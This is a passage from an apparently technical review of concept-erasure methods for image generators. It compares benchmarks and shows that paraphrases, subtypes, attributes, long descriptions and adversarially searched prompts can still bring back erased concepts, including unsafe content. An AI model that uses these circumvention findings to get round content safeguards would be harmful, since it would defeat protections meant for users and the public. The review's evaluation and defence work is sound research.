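$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c') - y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\lVert \epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term comes from ESD. The second trains the generator to make the same prediction for $M$ related expressions $c'$, and the third keeps its predictions for $N$ retained concepts $r$ unchanged. At each step, CRCE draws five expressions and three retained concepts at random from the training lists. The weights $w$ range from 0.2 to 1 and reflect the language model's confidence that each phrase belonged on its list.

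Xue and colleagues scored each picture by asking Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, a yes-or-no question: whether the picture showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for objects. All results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only CRCE used the listed expressions in training.

| Generator | Target's name | Listed expressions | Held-out expressions | Held-out retained concepts |
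|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 87 | 92 | 81 |
| ESD-x | 3 | 38 | 40 | 70 |
| UCE | 1 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| MACE | 2 | 12 | 9 | 69 |
| CRCE | 1 | 13 | 26 | 80 |

UCE has the lowest score on held-out expressions, 8%, but it also cut the score on retained concepts from 81% to 15%. A generator that can no longer draw a recognizable donkey will also fail to draw a horse for "thoroughbred", so the 8% is weak evidence that the edit reached the synonyms in particular.

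UCE did less damage in EMMA's tests, where it kept 86.0% of similar objects and also left more of the paraphrases working. Xue and colleagues used UCE's default settings, and the two papers don't provide enough detail to explain the difference.

ESD-x scored about the same on the listed and held-out expressions, so the two lists are probably about equally hard. CRCE's training lowered the score by 25 points on the listed expressions and by 14 on the held-out ones. Erasing some paraphrases seems to partly erase unlisted ones too.

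The benefit on new expressions could be much smaller than 14 points, because Xue and colleagues appear to have picked $M$ and $N$ using the same scores they report. They tried 16 combinations, and the one they chose had the lowest score on held-out expressions, 26%. The other 11 combinations in which $M$ and $N$ differed scored between 31% and 38%, not far below ESD-x's 40%. The four with $M = N$ scored between 48% and 56%, which is worse than ESD-x. The researchers suggest that too many examples interfere with each other, but one expression and one retained concept did as badly as ten of each.

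MACE erased more of the held-out expressions than CRCE without training on any of them, but it preserved fewer of the concepts meant to be kept. MACE combines a UCE-style rewrite of the cross-attention matrices with small trained additions for each target.

Many of the expressions are subtypes rather than synonyms. The list for "horse" includes "mare", "pony" and "racehorse", and one of the paper's examples for "cat" is "Siamese cat". Someone who wants to remove all horses would want these removed too. But when a score mixes subtypes with true synonyms, an editor can't tell from it whether an edit missed another word for the same thing or a narrower concept with a distinct appearance.

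The expressions for people and characters are a weaker test because the unedited generator drew the right celebrity for only 18% of the held-out expressions and the right character for 30%. Some phrases, such as "international film sensation" for Tom Cruise, are too vague to do much better. CRCE trained on "Gotham City antagonist" to erase the Joker, but Stable Diffusion associates Gotham City with Batman, so the edit also damaged pictures of Batman. Testing the phrase on the unedited generator first, as Bui and colleagues did with their synonyms, would probably have revealed this problem.

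### From the name to a long description

EMMA uses prompts that move away from a concept's name in steps. It covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven categories of unsafe content. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote up to ten variants of the name (such as "kitten" for "cat"), five one-sentence descriptions that avoid the name, and five longer versions of those descriptions. A long description of a dog mentions a loyal companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk. Each prompt produced 30 pictures.

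Wei and colleagues tested four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation, which trains the generator to treat the target as its anchor. They report the percentage of pictures without the target. The table instead gives the percentage in which the classifier still found the object.

| Prompt | Unedited | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 83.5 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
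| Variant | 59.1 | 59.4 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 78.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but they still appeared in nearly 30% of pictures from long descriptions. The unedited generator produces an object less often from a description than from its name, so the contrast is sharper when measured against the unedited rates. After ESD, objects appeared at 11% of the unedited rate for names, 30% for variants, 46% for short descriptions and 50% for long ones.

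For UCE the same calculation gives 18%, 34%, 31% and 34%. Nearly all of UCE's loss therefore comes from replacing the name, and longer descriptions add little. Its relatively high score on names may partly reflect the anchor. Wei and colleagues mapped "cat" to "animal", and a generator prompted with "animal" will sometimes draw a cat. MACE's anchor for objects was "sky", which avoids this problem. Measuring how often the unedited generator draws a cat for "animal" would show how much of UCE's 17.4% comes from the anchor.

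Concept Ablation barely worked on objects even when the prompt used the name, so its scores on descriptions are not evidence of how erasure spreads. The same is true of a fifth method, Forget-Me-Not, which tries to reduce the image's attention to the target's name. Wei and colleagues trained it for 35 steps on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it left 94.2% of named objects in place. Xue and colleagues had found 35 steps too few for most concepts and used 100.

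Four native English speakers read 94 of the descriptions and chose which of five concepts each one described. They were right every time for objects, 93% of the time for celebrities and 80% of the time for art styles. Choosing from five options is easier than naming the concept unaided, but the descriptions of objects still seem clear enough to count as requests for those objects.

Results in the other domains look better for erasure, mostly because the unedited generator often failed on the descriptions too.

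| Domain | Prompt | Unedited | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Name | 89.7 | 29.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| | Short description | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| | Long description | 7.5 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Art styles | Name | 67.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| | Short description | 18.6 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| | Long description | 10.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
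| Logos | Name | 42.7 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| | Short description | 20.0 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| | Long description | 15.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Unsafe content | Name | 52.9 | 40.5 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| | Short description | 24.7 | 22.1 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| | Long description | 39.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost never draws a particular celebrity from a description, so an edit has almost nothing to remove. With short descriptions of art styles, the style was absent from 81.4% of pictures before editing and from 88.4% after editing with MACE. The 88.4% looks excellent on EMMA's own scale, but by this measure the edit removed only about seven of the nineteen percentage points it could have removed.

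Some of the remaining detections may be false alarms. After Concept Ablation, the classifier detected the celebrity in 9.3% of pictures from short descriptions, more than twice the unedited model's rate. Trying to erase someone is unlikely to make descriptions of that person work better, so the classifier was probably wrong in some of these cases. Running it on pictures from unrelated prompts would show how often it raises false alarms.

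*Erasing with Precision* (2025) also found that proper nouns were often easy to erase regardless of the method, while some common nouns, such as "cat" and "dog", were difficult. This may be because the generator can produce a particular singer's likeness mainly from the singer's name, whereas its training captions refer to dogs in many different ways.

### Erasing paraphrases while keeping similar concepts

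A method can erase every paraphrase of "cat" by damaging everything that looks like a cat, so the paraphrase score needs to be read with a score for similar concepts that should survive. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, a benchmark that measures both. For "cat", the paraphrases are "kitten", "tabby" and "British shorthair", and the similar concepts are "tiger", "cheetah", "lynx" and "panther". The table gives the average percentage of pictures that CLIP recognized as the concept in the prompt, for ten animals such as cats, dogs and bears.

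| Generator | Target's name | Paraphrases | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE kept similar concepts almost intact, but most paraphrases still produced the target, nearly the reverse of its result in Xue and colleagues' table. Receler, which adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer, harmed similar concepts about as much as ESD did, but far fewer paraphrases still worked. Receler and AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, both train against prompts that bring the target back. Receler's result suggests that an edit can block more paraphrases without doing more harm to the target's neighbors. However, Xue and colleagues found that Receler preserved only 9% of their held-out retained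 objects, so this result may depend on the settings or the choice of concepts.

The paraphrases are again mostly subtypes. Those for "dog" are "puppy", "beagle" and "poodle", and those for "bear" include "polar bear". Averages over such mixed lists can hide large differences between paraphrases. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", CLIP recognized 19% of the pictures for "cat" and 19% for "tabby", but 87% for "kitten". Receler reduced "kitten" to 2% but also reduced "lynx" from 94% to 12%.

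The result for "seal" shows why the baseline needs to be checked for each word. CLIP recognized a seal in only 53% of the pictures the unedited generator made for "seal", compared with 95% for "fur seal", possibly because "seal" can also mean a stamp. After UCE had supposedly erased the concept, recognition for "seal" rose to 74%.

EraseBench also replaces painters' names with descriptions of their styles. The description of Van Gogh's style mentions a sunflower field, swirling brushstrokes and Post-Impressionism. CLIP recognized the intended style in 80.7% of the pictures the unedited generator made from such descriptions, and the share fell to 61.9% after ESD and 36.7% after MACE. In EMMA, which used a separate classifier trained on 129 style classes, the unedited generator scored at most 18.6% on descriptions of styles. EraseBench's prompts may be more effective because they name the movement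 and a typical subject, or CLIP may be responding to the sunflowers more than to the brushwork. Until someone scores pictures from both sets of prompts with one classifier, it is unclear how well descriptions can still produce a painter's style after an edit.

Amara and colleagues also tried adding similar concepts to the list of concepts to retain. As they added animals such as tigers and panthers while erasing "cat", the images of these animals improved, but the model gradually began to generate cats again. The algebra of UCE predicts this side effect. The evidence is a series of example pictures, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

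### When a description supplies the parts

A long description may give a generator enough detail to rebuild an erased concept. If a prompt asks for a furry companion with four legs, a wagging tail and a leash, the generator might assemble something like a dog from parts that it uses for other animals. A description can also suggest a scene that usually includes the object. EMMA's objects include forks, chairs and dining tables, and a detailed description of a fork will often suggest a meal, with a fork beside the plate. On this view, the erasure has not really failed, because the generator has rebuilt the target from the description.

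Whether the objection succeeds depends on the goal of the edit. If the goal was to stop prompts from producing dogs, the edit has failed however the dog got into the picture. The objection has more force against Wei and colleagues' conclusion that current methods remove concepts only superficially, because a dog assembled from general knowledge of fur and tails would not show that the edited generator still has its old knowledge of dogs.

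EMMA's results are evidence that the objection isn't a complete explanation. A variant such as "kitten" lists no parts and describes no scene, yet the erased objects returned more often for variants than for names after all three of the edits that worked. For MACE, the rate was 1.4% for names and 9.5% for variants, even though the unedited generator does worse on variants than on names. Some variants are subtypes, but the generator can't be building those from a list of body parts either.

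Tests with descriptions need the unedited generator as a control, to show how often the prompt works without an edit. This control can't show whether the prompt pointed to the concept or spelled out its parts, because the generator would draw a dog, for example, in either case. Telling these apart would take further comparisons, which EMMA and EraseBench don't include.

As with numerical searches, the most informative comparison would be with a generator that had never learned to draw dogs, trained with the same text encoder. If it produced as many apparent dogs from the descriptions as the edited generator did, the parts described would be enough to explain the result. If it produced strange foxes or patchwork animals while the edited generator produced convincing spaniels, the edit must have left some knowledge of dogs in place. Training such a generator takes a lot of compute, but a small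 one would be enough for a first test.

Changing the descriptions takes much less work. One version could keep the park, the leash and the ball but leave out the animal, to measure how often the scene alone produces a dog or leads the classifier to report one. Another could keep the tail, the fur and the walk but change a detail or two so that the text describes a fox. If an edited generator drew dogs as often for the fox description as for the original, it would be responding to the general setting. Dogs that appeared mainly when the details described a dog would suggest that the generator was reaching the erased concept through the paraphrase.

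These tests also need a control for length, because a long prompt might weaken an edit whatever it describes. Researchers could add the word "dog" to the same long description. If the dogs disappeared, the edit would still work in long prompts and would depend on the name. If they remained, the extra words would be overriding the edit. Researchers could also add a long, irrelevant passage after "a photo of a dog" to test whether the extra words have to describe the dog to override the edit.

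People should label a sample of the pictures without knowing which generator or prompt produced them. They should record whether the animal is clearly a dog or only vaguely like one, because a yes-or-no classifier can't make that distinction.

Other tests avoid wording almost entirely. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) covers the center of a picture with a white box for the generator to fill in, or gives it a partly denoised picture to finish, and runs the unedited model for comparison. A cleverly worded list of parts can't explain success in these tests, but the visible part of the picture can help in the same way. Paws and a tail around the box, for example, strongly suggest what belongs inside. These tests therefore also need a comparison with the generator that never learned dogs.

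The published tests also provide little evidence about newer text encoders. CRCE and EraseBench tested Stable Diffusion with CLIP, as did EMMA, except for one method it tested on the OpenCLIP version. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its edit holds up under rewording on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Z-Image, but the edit erased unsafe content, for which EMMA's descriptions worked much less reliably than for objects. With an encoder that handles descriptions better than CLIP, the unedited generator would score higher on celebrities and art styles, and an edit would have more paraphrases to block.

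## Tests with subtypes, attributes and combinations of words

A prompt can get around an edit even when it contains the target's name. After an editor has erased "bird", "a red bird" may still produce one. Papers on erasure treat this as a problem of composition, a word that also covers two different situations. A user may name a member of the erased category, such as "car" when the editor erased "vehicle", or ask for a combination of things the editor meant to keep, such as a horse with black and white stripes when the editor erased "zebra".

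If a model still draws a bird for "a red bird" after "bird" has been erased, the edit has not achieved even name removal, the weakest meaning of "erased". If it still draws a car on request after "vehicle" has been erased, the edit has not achieved prompt removal, provided that the editor wanted to remove all vehicles. If it draws a zebra for "a striped horse" after "zebra" has been erased, it is unclear whether any edit could prevent this without also damaging the model's ability to draw horses or stripes.

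### Adding words to the name

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested modified names with a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). The benchmark combines each of 79 everyday objects with up to three attributes: a size (small, medium or large), a color (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute can also be absent, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "cup" to "small red wooden cup", and the benchmark has 5,056 prompts in total.

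The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn, RECE and SPM. RECE repeats UCE's calculation on embeddings that still bring the target back, and SPM trains small modules and adds them to the generator. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check them for the object. The table gives CLIP's percentages, and the other models' results were within three points.

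| Generator | Object found, prompts to erase | Object found, prompts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |

Of the 64 prompts for each object, 63 contain at least one modifier, so the middle column mostly describes modified names. Wei and colleagues, who also tested 79 everyday objects, found that only 1.4% of pictures still showed the object after MACE when the prompt used the plain name. The two studies scored pictures differently, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.4% and 28.7%. Adding a few ordinary adjectives to the name seems to make an edit considerably less effective.

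Saha and colleagues also measured each prompt's distance from the target by the cosine similarity of the CLIP embeddings and by the number of attributes added, dropped or changed. The erased object reappeared more often with prompts farther from the target, while damage to retained objects was worst with prompts close to it. After the researchers erased "cup", the checks found a cup in about 8 to 10% of pictures, but the rate for wine glasses also fell from 91% to between 41 and 48%.

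UCE's formula predicts both trends when the editor protects no other concepts, because the edit then spreads in proportion to overlap with the erased concept. Modifiers reduce this overlap even at the position of the concept's name, since CLIP's vector for "car" changes when "small red wooden" comes before it.

The amount of damage to retained objects is more doubtful. Most of the 78 other objects have little to do with the target, and Bui and colleagues had found that erasing a concept left nearly everything outside its group unharmed. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) also used SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though to remove explicit content. The generator drew a single requested object 92.5% of the time before the edit and 94.7% after it. SEE's 53.3% for the same method may therefore reflect its settings or its choice of targets. The trends with distance are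 more reliable because they compare prompts given to the same edited generator.

The baseline also matters for individual objects. According to Saha and colleagues, forks, beds and toasters are easy to erase, while cars, couches and teddy bears are difficult. But the unedited generator drew the "easy" objects for only about 38% of their prompts and the "difficult" ones for more than 95%. After erasure with SPM, forks appeared in 21.4% of pictures and teddy bears in 85.9%. These are 57% and 88% of the unedited rates, so a difference remains, but it is much smaller than the difference between the raw rates.

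### Erasing the variants one after another

One remedy is to erase "red couch", "large couch" and the other variants as well, and Saha and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. When they erased all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" in a single edit, the generators still drew couches and bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. No method then produced a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

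For methods like UCE, the algebra offers an explanation. Suppose that the variants are so similar that they amount to one target vector of length 1, that the anchor is at right angles to it, and that the editor retains nothing. A single edit leaves part of the difference between the target's output and the anchor's output. With $n$ variants, the fraction left is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+n}\ \text{ for one joint edit},\qquad \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\right)^{n}\ \text{ for } n \text{ edits in a row}.$$

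With $\lambda = 1$ and three variants, the joint edit leaves a quarter of the difference and the successive edits leave an eighth. UCE penalizes each edit only for how much it changes the matrix from the previous version, so a series of edits can move the matrix much farther from the original than a joint edit does. Damage to other concepts can build up for the same reason. Saha and colleagues report only how often the target appeared in their comparison, so their results don't show how much the extra erasure damaged other concepts.

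### Naming a member of the category

SEE also sorts its objects into 11 categories. Saha and colleagues erased the word for a category and prompted the generator for members of that category, with and without modifiers. After erasing "vehicle", for instance, they asked for cars, buses and red cars, and used CLIP to check whether the pictures matched "vehicle" better than the other category names.

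| Erased word | Examples of members | Unedited | Range after the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | chair, bed | 97.0 | 89.4 to 97.0 |
| vehicle | car, boat | 95.7 | 91.6 to 95.4 |
| kitchen | fork, bowl | 94.5 | 58.9 to 66.1 |
| food | pizza, apple | 94.3 | 87.9 to 93.8 |
| animal | dog, zebra | 92.6 | 89.7 to 94.8 |
| accessory | umbrella, tie | 91.7 | 75.4 to 81.6 |
| outdoor | bench, stop sign | 91.0 | 88.9 to 93.3 |
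| appliance | oven, toaster | 91.0 | 87.8 to 91.0 |
| sports | kite, skis | 88.3 | 81.0 to 84.8 |
| electronic | laptop, cell phone | 86.0 | 78.6 to 81.2 |
| indoor | clock, vase | 86.0 | 57.4 to 62.2 |

Vehicles still appeared in more than 90% of pictures with every method. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% for every method (the paper's text lists eight, but "electronic" and three others fall below 80%). Three vision-language models gave similar results.

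The large drops for "kitchen" and "indoor" probably don't mean that these edits spread further, because these categories describe where objects such as forks and clocks are found, not what kind of object they are. The check tested for the category, not the object, so a picture that kept the fork but lost the kitchen around it could count as a successful erasure. Categories that do name a kind of object, such as "vehicle", "animal" and "food", hardly changed.

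Saha and colleagues interpret the category results as a failure of erasure and call them alarming. Their reading makes sense if the editor wanted to stop the system from drawing vehicles. People who want a picture of a vehicle rarely type "vehicle", so an edit that works only on that word does almost nothing.

But the edits arguably did what the editor requested. The paper's example pictures show that all the methods suppressed "food" when the prompt used that word, and nobody had specified "pizza". An editor gives the method a word or its vector, without a list of the things the word covers. Other benchmarks would even count the survival of some of those things as a success. Amara and colleagues wanted tigers and lynxes to survive the erasure of "cat", although both belong to the cat family. Xue and colleagues, however, wanted "pony" to disappear along with "horse".

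Prompt removal clearly failed for vehicles, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether erasure reaches paraphrases, because "car" names a type of vehicle and isn't another way of saying "vehicle". An editor can also list the types of vehicle, which is far easier than listing every description of a car.

A member of an erased category can also survive an edit that affects it, for the same reason that "puppy" can survive a full replacement of "dog". After "vehicle" is erased, the difference between "car" and "vehicle" remains, and it contains most of what distinguishes a car from other vehicles.

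A better test of whether erasure can spread through a category would erase several of its members. Researchers could erase seven of SEE's eight vehicles by name, then prompt the model for the eighth, or for a tractor, which isn't on the list. For comparison, they would also prompt it for non-vehicles whose embeddings are equally close to those of the erased vehicles. If the edit degraded images of the vehicles that weren't erased more than images of the non-vehicles, it would have affected something that vehicles share.

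### Erasing a combination and keeping its members

Sometimes an editor wants to remove only a combination of concepts, such as cats in a sketch style, and keep photographs of cats and sketches of other things. Ordinary edits do this badly. In one example from Saha and colleagues, every method shown left the model unable to draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch".

Conversely, a modifier can remain after its noun is erased, and the generator may apply it to another object. Saha and colleagues tested edited generators on prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where "bench" was the target for erasure. In one example the bench disappeared and the bird turned wooden. Across their tests, CLIP detected the target's attribute on the other object in 35% of the unedited generator's pictures and in 52 to 61% after editing.

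Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, developed a method for combinations, called COGFD. Two GPT-4 agents first list phrases that mean the same as the target combination or something narrower, and split each phrase into its members. COGFD then trains the generator on these lists. For a prompt $p$, let $D(p)$ be the difference between the edited and the original generator's noise predictions, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with members $c_1$ and $c_2$, the loss is

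$$\alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1)+D(c_2)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1 .$$

The first term of the loss falls as the prediction for "a cat in sketch style" moves away from the original prediction. The second term rises if the prediction for either "cat" or "sketch style" on its own moves. COGFD has no anchor, so the loss doesn't specify what the generator should draw instead.

Restricting training to early steps made a large difference. Training on the first quarter of the denoising process lowered the CLIP score for the combinations from 33.13 to 22.38, while the score for their members fell only from 31.40 to 29.75. Training on the last quarter lowered the combinations' score only to 30.97. A generator seems to determine which things appear together while it forms the rough shapes.

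Nie and colleagues compared COGFD with older methods using 100 pairs of an object and a painting style. They trained each generator until a classifier could recognize neither the object nor the style in pictures for the erased pair. Then they tested other pairs that shared the erased pair's object or style.

| Method | Object recognized, same object in other styles | Style recognized, same style with other objects |
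|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn, which retrains only the weights that respond most strongly to the target, largely kept the object but lost the style. Forget-Me-Not largely kept the style but lost the object. COGFD kept both much better. The stopping rule may exaggerate COGFD's advantage, because breaking up the combination was not enough to meet it. A photograph of a cat, for example, does not combine a cat with the sketch style, but it would still have counted as a failure. The older methods therefore had to continue until they had suppressed both the object and the style for that prompt.

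COGFD changes only the cross-attention layers and leaves the text encoder frozen. It is therefore evidence that a generator can learn to treat a phrase differently from the words in it. Changing the key and value matrices wouldn't be enough if the embedding were a simple sum. If the change $D_W$ to a matrix leaves both members alone, so that $D_W v_{\text{cat}} = 0$ and $D_W v_{\text{sketch}} = 0$, then

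$$D_W\,(v_{\text{cat}} + v_{\text{sketch}}) = 0,$$

and the combination also stays the same. COGFD must make use of something else, either the queries and the softmax in the same layers or the fact that CLIP's vector for a later word depends on the earlier ones. In the second case, the encoder's habit of giving each phrase its own vectors helps the editor.

COGFD still relies on a list of phrases. When Nie and colleagues left out the phrases with the same meaning, the score for the erased combinations rose from 22.38 to 27.72. The method worked on other wordings largely because GPT-4 had generated similar ones.

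### A zebra from a horse and stripes

All the prompts in SEE name an object. Someone could also describe a zebra as a horse with black and white stripes, using only concepts that the editor wants to keep. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to expect such prompts to work in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Generative models are useful because they can produce things that weren't in their training data, so removing every picture of a thing and retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee that the new model can't draw it. Editing a model that has already learned the concept can hardly guarantee this either.

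Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate the problem with animals. Suppose that a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A model that has lost "tiger" must still represent "big" and "striped", because "zebra" depends on them. Their argument is about language models, which can reason with a definition given in the prompt. An image generator would have to draw the combination correctly, and experiments are needed to test whether it can.

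For images, Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs in which the character appears, so the example shows how difficult it is to find every source, but not that a generator can assemble a character it has never seen.

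Experiments with small models provide better evidence. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that diffusion models trained on 75% of the possible pairings of colors and shapes drew both the color and the shape correctly for every pairing they had not seen. The number of different pairings mattered more than the number of pictures. Every color and shape had appeared in at least one training pairing, just as a model edited to erase zebras but keep horses and stripes still has both components.

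Large generators are less reliable when a familiar arrangement competes with the requested one. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but often failed with a horse riding an astronaut. The more common a relation was in the training data, the worse the model drew its reverse. A request for a striped horse would similarly favor a zebra, since nearly every striped, horse-like animal in the training pictures is one. The unedited generator may therefore draw a familiar zebra rather than combine a horse with stripes.

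Details that the prompt doesn't mention could help to show whether an edited generator is recalling the erased concept or assembling it from parts it retained. A zebra has a short, upright mane, large rounded ears and a tufted tail. If a generator edited to erase zebras drew these for "a horse with black and white stripes", it would still be using what it had learned from pictures of zebras, and the paraphrase would have reached the erased concept. A horse with a long, flowing mane and painted-looking stripes would suggest that the generator had combined the retained concepts of a horse and stripes.

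A plain brown horse could mean that the edit succeeded or that it made the generator worse at combining things. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both objects for 35.1% of prompts that asked for two. This fell to 24.0% after ESD and 24.2% after MACE, but only to 32.3% after SPM. The generators edited with ESD and MACE still drew single objects about 90% of the time. Researchers testing whether the zebra was erased would therefore also need to ask for a horse with orange spots, before and after the edit.

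Comparing the edited generator with one trained without zebras would be even more informative, but it is hard to decide which training pictures to leave out. Bogen and colleagues raise this problem with Spiderman, where removing the official pictures may leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. For zebras, the doubtful cases include toy animals and zebra-print sofas. Searching the captions for both words in a combination is a useful start. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) did this for a cow jumping over a candlestick and found two captions that mentioned both, but none that described the scene.

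The argument from generalization is most convincing for concepts like the zebra, whose appearance a short description can nearly specify. It is weaker for a particular person's face, because few people could write a description precise enough to replace the name. Even before any edit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost never drew the right celebrity from Wei and colleagues' descriptions. The argument also doesn't depend on a frozen encoder, because an encoder that returned nothing useful for "zebra" would still supply vectors for "horse" and "stripes".

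If assembly works, the editor has to accept the striped horse, give up some ability to draw horses or stripes, or erase their combination as COGFD does. Erasing the combination is difficult when a prompt contains both members but should be kept, as with "a horse beside a striped tent". Nie and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover this case, because its test pairs share only one member with the erased pair. The generator would have to distinguish this prompt from "a striped horse beside a tent", which uses the same words in a different order, and CLIP's training does little to make the encoder represent them differently.

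## Experiments that change the text encoder or its output

If a model still generates puppies after "dog" is erased because its frozen text encoder returns a separate vector for "puppy", then changing the encoder should remove them. Editing the encoder should also leave fewer paraphrases that still produce dogs than editing the generator does, with no more damage to images of cats and wolves.

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, UCE amounts to applying one fixed linear map to the encoder's output, and paraphrases of the target concept still produce it. This is a reason to doubt that changing the encoder's output is enough to erase a concept. But an edit inside the encoder can do more than a fixed map, because the encoder's layers combine the words of a prompt before returning any vectors. Researchers have tried retraining the encoder on a few pictures, training it against prompts that bring the target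 back, and subtracting the target from its output.

### Retraining on four pictures

An early method needs only four photographs and less than ten seconds per concept. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, pair photographs of the target with captions that name it, add noise to the photographs, and let the frozen generator predict the noise with the help of the encoder's vectors. Ordinary training would reduce the prediction error, but this method increases it:

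$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\psi(y))\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the encoder's weights and $y$ for the caption. The encoder learns to return vectors that don't help the generator draw the target. (The survey by Xie and colleagues prints this loss as one to minimize, which would have the opposite effect.) The loss has no term for retained concepts, so their only protection is that training stops after eight to ten updates.

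The editor doesn't choose an anchor either. After erasure, the prompt "Eiffel Tower" still produced a tower of some kind, and "Snoopy" produced a dog. Fuchi and Takagi consider these results more natural than the unrelated pictures ESD often produces. The results also imply that each name's meaning shifted only slightly, and the meaning of a description of the Eiffel Tower may shift even less.

They erased ten object classes, one at a time, and generated 100 pictures of each from the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name. On average, a classifier recognized the class in 2.6% of the pictures, down from 85%. "French horn" and "tench", a fish, disappeared after one pass through the four photographs. "Golf ball" disappeared much more slowly, and the classifier recognized it in 100%, 92%, 45%, 26% and 15% of the pictures after successive passes.

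The results for "church" are contradictory. The classifier found no churches in the 100 pictures, but Fuchi and Takagi present "church" as a failure, with example pictures, and suggest that the word covers too large a region of the encoder's space. Perhaps the classifier gave the remaining buildings another label. Fuchi and Takagi didn't test synonyms or descriptions for any class, so the method's low average is evidence only that it removes the class names.

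Its effect on retained concepts depends on how close they are to the target. Erasing Monet's style hardly changed the quality of pictures for general captions; the FID went from 13.90 to 13.95. But the FID between pictures in Van Gogh's style before and after the edit was 252, compared with 49 for UCE. These figures come from a few hundred pictures each, too few for a precise FID, but the gap is very large.

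### Training against hard cases

AdvUnlearn trains the encoder on prompts that get around its own edit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternate between two steps. A numerical search first finds an altered version $c^*$ of the target's prompt that makes the current system draw the target again. The encoder then trains on this hard case with the loss

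$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,r)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is ESD's loss. The second keeps the noise predictions for retained prompts $r$ close to the original ones. The retained prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model has removed those related to the target. Training takes 1,000 rounds.

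Zhang and colleagues tested the result with a different search over text prompts. After AdvUnlearn erased "church", this search still succeeded for 6% of the test prompts, compared with 60% after ESD. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 2% and 36%. AdvUnlearn raised the FID on general captions from 16.70 to 18.06 when it erased "church" and to 16.96 when it erased Van Gogh's style.

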